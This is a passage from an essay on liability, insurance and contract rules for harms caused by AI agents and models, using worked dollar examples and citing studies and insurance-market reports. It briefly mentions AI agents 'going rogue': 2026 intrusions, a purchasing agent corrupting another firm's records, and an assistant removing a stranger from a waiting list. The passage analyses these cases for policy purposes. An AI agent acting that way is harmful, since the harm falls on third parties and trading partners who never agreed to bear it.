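A developer that looks for dangers in its product may find evidence that can be used against it in court. Ramakrishnan argues that this discourages companies from testing their products and from publishing what they find. A record of careful tests can help a company defend itself, but it can also help a plaintiff prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew about the risk. A company that knew about a risk and ignored it may have to pay punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant.

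Makers of other dangerous products have the same temptation, but regulators often require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable system for AI development. This especially troubles him because so much of the expertise is inside the companies, and society depends on them to discover poorly understood risks.

Ramakrishnan considers strict liability at best a partial cure for a developer's incentive to stay ignorant. A developer that has to pay regardless of fault can't escape liability by pleading ignorance, but proof of bad conduct would still bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more damaging, because the developer can no longer defend itself by showing that it was careful.

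His example is a developer choosing between releasing a powerful model for download and running it on its own servers, where it can log what customers do. Suppose the hosted version would cause $50 million of harm, of which victims could trace 90% to the developer. The downloadable version would cause $100 million, but victims could trace only 20%. A strictly liable developer would expect to pay $45 million for the safer choice and $20 million for the more dangerous one. The developer has the same incentive under a negligence rule, but a court might find the choice itself careless.

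This is a good argument against relying on strict liability alone, but a weaker one for negligence, because a victim who cannot trace the model cannot sue for negligence either. Reliable records of which agent and which model acted would reduce the temptation under both rules. A developer that pays for the residual loss has a clear reason to test in private, because finding a flaw early is cheaper than paying for the accidents. It has less reason to publish the results, because most of the benefit goes to competitors and the public.

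Ramakrishnan suggests several laws that would change the calculation:

- A developer that injured someone would pay extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm or disclose it.
- It would also pay extra if it had not hired competent independent investigators to examine risks of that kind.
- After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had hired no such investigators.
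- Extra damages or personal liability could also follow if the company had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the catastrophe.

He doubts that these would be enough and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks, with outsiders checking that they do.

Haykel discusses the opposite approach, which would give immunity from liability to developers that accept outside audits and publish information about their systems. Developers would no longer have to fear that test results will end up in a lawsuit. But immunity would return the residual loss to the second wholesaler and remove the developer's financial reason to fix what the audit found, unless the auditor could require a fix. A narrower protection seems better, in which courts could refuse to treat a voluntary disclosure as evidence of fault but still make the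 developer pay for the accident.

Companies disclosed embarrassing facts about the 2026 intrusions despite the prospect of liability. Anthropic searched its own records and reported break-ins that two of the victims had not noticed. This is encouraging, but no one can know how many incidents went undetected because companies chose not to look for them.

### Evidence on innovation

Developers often warn that liability will keep useful products off the market. Some of the best field evidence on this comes from the medical device industry, which spends heavily on research and faces many product liability suits.

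*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studies a sudden rise in liability risk for American companies that supplied polymers to makers of medical implants. It compares how innovation changed in the affected technologies and in others. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly.

So the damage appeared one step down the supply chain from the companies whose liability had increased. An AI developer resembles the polymer supplier, and the many firms that build specialised agents on its models resemble the implant makers. If hospitals or payment firms brought in only a small part of its revenue, a developer facing new liability might refuse to supply those markets. It could continue its research on general models, while the firms that depended on the developer would lose their main component.

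In a later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) examine lawsuits against leading makers of medical devices. They find that after litigation over a type of device, the defendants and other companies making that type became less likely to introduce new products. The decline did not spread to other types of device, and the companies' patenting did not slow.

Together, the two studies suggest that a general collapse of research is unlikely but a retreat from particular uses is quite possible. They provide less evidence on whether that retreat is harmful, because patent counts don't show whether the missing implants would have helped patients or failed inside them. Liability may also lead to more repairs and fewer withdrawals in software than in medical devices, because a developer can correct an agent within days of an accident, whereas a device takes years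 to develop and changes little once implanted.

Lawsuits against AI developers provide more direct but much rougher evidence. According to Ramakrishnan, plaintiffs who sued OpenAI in 2025 over suicides allege that the company moved the launch of its GPT-4o model to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by a day, and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. In its answer to one of the suits, OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health. If the allegation is true, the threat of lawsuits in early 2024 was too weak to stop OpenAI from shortening its testing. That would not be surprising, since courts had barely begun to hear such cases.

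Several developers now monitor conversations for signs that a user is in distress. The lawsuits and bad publicity came at the same time, and either or both may have contributed. In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests before any court had ordered either company to pay for the intrusions. Reputation evidently matters to them when the victim is well known and the story is dramatic. A garbled order that ruins a wholesaler's stock records for a day will not make the news, so the incentive to prevent that kind of harm depends more on liability, provided that somebody can afford to bring the claim.

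## Insolvency, insurance and agreements made in advance

Damages make a company careful only if it has the money to pay them. A developer with $5 billion in assets loses the same $5 billion whether it causes $20 billion of harm or $200 billion, so it has no financial reason to worry about harm beyond what it can pay.

Small operators can be in the same position. Suppose the first wholesaler runs its purchasing agent through a separate company that has only $5,000 in assets. As before, an accident costs the second wholesaler $10,000. If the second wholesaler is careful, the first can cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 6% by spending $300 a month on care. Under strict liability with a contributory negligence defence, the small company expects to lose $500 (10% of its $5,000) if it is careless. If it is careful, it pays $300 for care and expects to lose another $300 (6% of its $5,000),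 which is $100 more in total than if it were careless.

Under negligence, a careful company pays the $300 cost of care but owes no damages, so it takes care if it has more than $3,000. Under strict liability, it takes care only if it has more than $7,500, because care makes it less likely to owe damages but doesn't rule them out.

Neither rule works if the operator has less than $3,000 in assets. An agent costs little to run, so an operator can easily have less than that, and some might deliberately keep their assets that low.

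### A harm larger than the developer

Ramakrishnan uses this difference to argue for a negligence rule when an AI developer could cause a catastrophe. In his simplest example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. The more profitable release would cause $5 trillion of damage in a disaster, and the other would cause $1 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to prefer the smaller disaster, since either would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful.

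In his more detailed example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in harm. The risk is 2% without precautions, and the developer can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns, in millions of dollars, are calculated from his figures.

| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
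| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

The comprehensive regime is by far the best for society. But the developer can lose only its $5 billion, so it counts a 1% risk of disaster as a cost of $50 million instead of the true $2 billion, and chooses the basic regime.

If courts treat anything less than the advanced regime as negligent, the developer can adopt that regime for $50 million and owe nothing. It would expect to lose $60 million with the basic regime, so it switches. If courts correctly identify the comprehensive regime as the best of the three and require it, compliance costs $200 million, so the developer keeps the basic regime, which is the worst.

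Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both safer regimes, depending on how closely courts' judgments follow the reductions in risk. His figures support this for the advanced regime, as long as the developer thinks a court would be less than 40% likely to find it inadequate. They don't support it for the comprehensive regime, because a developer that considers only its own money will not spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million, however well courts judge.

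A richer developer would behave better under either rule, but it would need a lot of money. Under a negligence rule that required the comprehensive regime, it would choose that regime if it had more than $30 billion, compared with more than $37.5 billion under strict liability.

A negligence rule may also help those who argue for safety inside the company. As Ramakrishnan points out, it lets a general counsel tell the directors that following the best safety practices might save the company from ruin even if disaster strikes. Under strict liability, the lawyer can say only that good practices make a disaster less likely. This advantage seems real but modest, given the large gap between $60 million and $200 million.

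### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can cover damages that an operator cannot pay. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends making insurance compulsory for some uses of AI, much as the law does for cars. Victims would then have at least a minimum amount of cover to claim against, and insurers could charge less to companies that met safety standards.

Suppose Ramakrishnan's developer had to carry $35 billion of cover on top of its own $5 billion, and the insurer charged a premium equal to its expected payout. The premium would be $350 million under the basic regime, $175 million under the advanced and $35 million under the comprehensive. Adding the cost of each regime and the risk to the developer's own assets brings the totals to $410 million, $250 million and $240 million. A strictly liable developer would therefore choose the comprehensive regime,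 even though it could still pay for only a fifth of the possible harm.

This works only if the insurer can tell the regimes apart. If it charged the same premium for all three, the developer would again compare $60 million, $75 million and $205 million and choose the basic regime.

Insurers must also be willing to sell the policy. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, so $35 billion may be close to the limit. For larger disasters, they suggest considering a mutual insurer owned by the leading developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe happens, and government support. Governments have sometimes had to step in after a disaster anyway. When terrorism insurance collapsed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, construction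 projects stopped and airliners stayed grounded until governments intervened.

Free government support would weaken the incentive to take care. A government could charge for support according to risk, as an insurer does, but it would have the same difficulty telling safe developers from dangerous ones.

Weil and his co-authors would also expand punitive damages to deal with catastrophes too large to insure, and they mention liability for near misses. This would charge a company while it can still pay. Suppose the basic regime also had a 50% chance of causing a smaller accident that revealed the same weakness. The developer's assets leave $195 billion of the possible disaster uncovered, so a 1% chance of that disaster has an uncovered expected cost of $1.95 billion. Extra damages of $3.9 billion for the smaller accident would make the developer bear that expected cost in advance, and it could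 afford them. However, a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened, which leaves a lot of room for error.

Compulsory insurance is much easier to arrange for the grocer's delivery robot. An ordinary insurer can easily pay for a broken wrist, many robots will do the same job, and an insurer could offer a discount for a lower top speed at corners.

### Liability caps and shipowners' clubs

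Shipowners rarely have to pay for all of a very large loss. Under a 1976 international convention, the cap on an owner's liability rises with the size of the ship. An owner loses this protection if it caused the loss on purpose, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result. The United States has an older rule that bases the cap on the ship's value after the accident. When the container ship *Dali* brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024 and killed six workers, its owner and manager asked a court to limit their liability to about $44 million.

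A cap on liability has the same effect on care as a shortage of money. If the law capped the first wholesaler's liability at $5,000 per accident, a wealthy wholesaler would make the same calculation as the company that owned only $5,000, and strict liability would not make it careful. The main argument for caps is that they make insurance easier to buy, because the insurer knows the maximum it might have to pay. A victim may do better with a capped claim against an insured owner than with an unlimited claim against a bankrupt one. But a legislature that adopts a cap should set it high enough that owners still have a financial reason to take care.

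Shipowners' clubs show how an industry can insure risks that ordinary insurers avoid. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) traces them to a British statute of 1854 that exposed owners to large claims for injuries and damage to other people's property. Insurers did not want to cover these claims, so owners set up the first club in 1855. Members own the club and pay into a common fund. A large claim against one member costs them all money, which gives each a reason to care how the others run their ships. Clubs set safety and training requirements, and can raise a member's fees or refuse to insure that member.

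Twelve clubs now insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share any claim above about $10 million, and for 2025–26 they bought outside reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for claims of up to $3.1 billion. They have also agreed to share still larger losses, up to a limit of about $9 billion.

Afroze proposes similar pools for AI, starting with finance, health care and human resources. Developers and the companies that use their systems would have to join if they were above a certain size, for example if they used AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. Membership would be compulsory because the safest companies might otherwise stay out, leaving the pool with the worst risks. A victim would claim from the pool without having to prove fault, and the pool would recover the money from any member whose negligence had caused the harm.

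That design closely resembles the best rule for the pedestrian and the two robots, which is strict liability to the victim, with fault determining who finally pays. It also lets the victim claim directly against the pool, which improves on the traditional practice of shipowners' clubs. Those clubs usually reimburse a member only after the member has paid the victim, so the victim may get nothing if the shipowner is bankrupt.

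The comparison with shipping is weaker for very large losses. Ships usually sink independently of one another, but a flaw in a widely used model could cause accidents for every member at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Afroze would spread claims between $50 million and $500 million across the pools for different sectors, but those pools could face claims at the same time, since a hospital and a bank might both rely on the same faulty model.

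A mutual for the leading developers would at least make the companies that can fix such a flaw pay for it. They understand each other's technology better than an outside insurer, but they compete fiercely and might not want rivals to inspect their safety work. Afroze proposes protecting the pools from competition law so that members could agree on prices and safety standards, but large companies could also use that power to keep smaller ones out.

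### What insurers covered in 2025 and 2026

Most business insurance policies do not mention agents. Insurance coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", because a policy may cover a loss simply by not excluding it (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was of this kind, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer that has not thought about a risk does not charge for it, so a careless operator may pay the same premium as a careful one.

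Insurers have started to exclude harms caused by AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a trained system that can create content or responses, including text and code. The purchasing agent probably fits that definition. The grocer's robot might fit too if a similar model steers it, in which case a general liability policy with this exclusion would not cover the pedestrian's wrist injury. A rule that relies on the grocer to pay her might then leave her uncompensated.

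Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes two narrower AI exclusions, one limited to finished products and completed work and the other to harms such as defamation. In July, an executive who had helped write the exclusions did not know how many insurers were adopting them. The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. It also excludes claims over a policyholder's failure to spot content that someone else made with AI, so a business might lose protection because of what another company's agent sent it.

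Cyber insurers have been more accommodating. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers are mostly clarifying how their existing terms apply to AI. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face closely resembles the events these policies already cover, and the coverage includes forensic investigations and lost business. The corrupted inventory is harder to fit under these policies because no hacker was involved and the purchasing agent had permission to send orders. Some insurers may decide that a costly mistake by an authorised agent is not a cyber event.

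Specialist companies are trying to fill the gap. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, combining safety standards, audits and insurance for agents, and Fortune (2025) reported that its prices would reflect how safe each system was. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says its agents went through 5,835 technical tests for the certificate that makes this insurance available. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a start-up, Harbor, that wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. Rosanes' *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (2026) reports on a November product for smaller firms that covers situations outside standard cyber and general liability policies.

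Testing matters more here than in most insurance because past claims are a poor guide. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so last year's claims came from much less capable agents. Insurers may also be too relaxed. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only a fifth of businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

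Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and his co-authors think insurers could offer policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if they cooperate on data and standards. Insurers have cooperated like this before. When electricity began causing fires, they helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test equipment, and its mark became a condition for getting insurance.

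But the same paper advises insurers to exclude losses that start with a failure at the company supplying the model, since one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. This makes sense for insurers but leaves operators uninsured against a failure they can do little to prevent. If the law also leaves the residual loss with operators, they may have nobody to pass it to. Making the developer pay would at least place the loss on the company that can correct the model.

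Insurance experts disagree about whether coverage for AI will develop as cyber insurance did. Lyons says that insurers' exclusions for hacking twenty years ago led to a large market in separate cyber policies, and thinks the new exclusions are repeating that pattern faster. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, quotes Anat Lior, who doubts that exclusions will spread in the same way because AI has so many uses. Lior thinks ordinary policies may absorb the risk, although insurers might not revise them properly until after a major loss.

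### Agreements to bear one's own losses

Operators who expect to deal with each other can agree in advance on a different rule from the one a court would apply. American law requires a company with a space launch licence to exchange waivers with its customers and contractors. Each then bears the damage to its own property and the cost of injuries to its own employees, regardless of who was careless.

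Oil and gas companies have similar "knock for knock" agreements offshore. If a supply ship hits a drilling platform, each owner pays for its own repairs.

These agreements make particular sense when one side could never pay for damage to the other's property. A small shipping firm cannot replace a $500 million platform, so the right to sue it would be worth little. The platform's owner knows its value and can insure it directly. The shipping firm does not have to buy a second policy for the same risk, and nobody has to argue about who was at fault.

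However, such an agreement brings back the weak incentives of a rule that leaves losses where they fall. In the earlier examples, a fault rule kept the total cost of care and accidents at $1,200 a month. With a waiver, the total rises to $1,300 for the two wholesalers and $1,500 for two robot operators with equal losses. The waiver is therefore worthwhile if it saves the wholesalers more than $100 a month in legal and insurance costs, or the robot operators more than $300.

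Launch companies would try hard to avoid an explosion anyway, because they have so much of their own at stake. But the first wholesaler may lose at most a trading partner when its agent ruins somebody else's records.

The wholesalers could keep the waiver and write the most useful precautions into their contract. For example, the contract could require the purchasing agent to use a published order format and the inventory agent to reject anything else, and it could let either side suspend trading if the other broke the rules. This would preserve much of the incentive for care without a lawsuit over every accident. The waiver should also exclude deliberate or reckless harm, since neither side would sensibly agree to pay for such harm.

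Most agents will deal with too many others for their operators to negotiate separate contracts. Offshore contractors in Britain have partly solved this problem with a common deed. Companies that have no contract with each other can sign it, and each signatory then bears its own losses in accidents involving the others.

### Terms set by platforms and payment networks

A platform where agents trade can achieve the same thing by making every operator accept its terms on joining. Card networks have done this for payments for decades, and some of their rules encourage care. In October 2015, American networks generally made shops without chip readers responsible for losses from counterfeit copies of chip cards used there. This works like a negligence rule with a very simple standard, because the shop knows exactly which precaution will protect it and nobody has to investigate how carefully the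 cashier checked the card.

A network for agents could make an operator pay for any disputed order that its agent had not signed, or that exceeded a signed spending limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, provides some of the evidence such a rule would need, because it lets users digitally sign what they authorise an agent to buy. The network's rules or a court would still have to determine who pays when an agent exceeds that authorisation.

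Other terms mainly protect the company that writes them. Software suppliers often limit their liability to roughly what the customer paid in the past year. Suppose the second wholesaler pays a platform $1,000 a year and has a 30% chance each year of losing $10,000 through a flaw that the platform could fix for $500. The fix would save $3,000 a year in expected losses. But if liability is capped at the annual fee, the platform expects to pay only $300 a year, so it does not fix the flaw.

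A wholesaler that understood this would pay $500 more for a platform that fixed the flaw, and competition might then solve the problem. That is much less likely if every platform offers the same terms or if customers cannot judge the risk, and the man who wanted a better place in his gym class almost certainly did not compare liability clauses before choosing a platform.

A liability cap or waiver is easiest to defend between businesses that deal with each other repeatedly and know what they are giving up, and hardest to defend when a platform uses its standard terms to avoid paying for mistakes that only it could have prevented.

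### Why the terms cannot bind a bystander

The grocer and the pharmacy can decide by contract which of them finally pays for the pedestrian's broken wrist, but they cannot reduce what they owe her, because she has not agreed to anything. Similarly, the countries that run the International Space Station waived most claims against each other, but not an injured person's own claim.

If two operators could sign away a third party's rights, they would have good reason to do so. In the earlier example, they spend $600 a month on care because they would otherwise have to pay her. Without that liability, they would save the $600, and her expected loss would rise from $600 to $1,500. Both operators would gain, but she would lose more than they gained together.

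Platform terms can make this distinction less clear. The customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list may have clicked to accept the booking service's terms, which might include a waiver of claims against other users. Accepting those terms is weak consent to being removed by a stranger's AI assistant. A legislature could make such waivers ineffective against anyone who was not running an agent, while letting operators waive claims against each other.

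Joint and several liability protects the pedestrian only if at least one operator can pay. If the grocer was careless but is now bankrupt, the careful pharmacy has to pay the full $10,000, and its claim against the grocer is worthless. That is hard on the pharmacy, but it gives it a reason to ask for proof of insurance before agreeing to share a delivery route. A platform could demand the same proof from every operator that joins. When robots meet by chance on a pavement, their operators have had no opportunity to ask for it, so the law would have to require the insurance.
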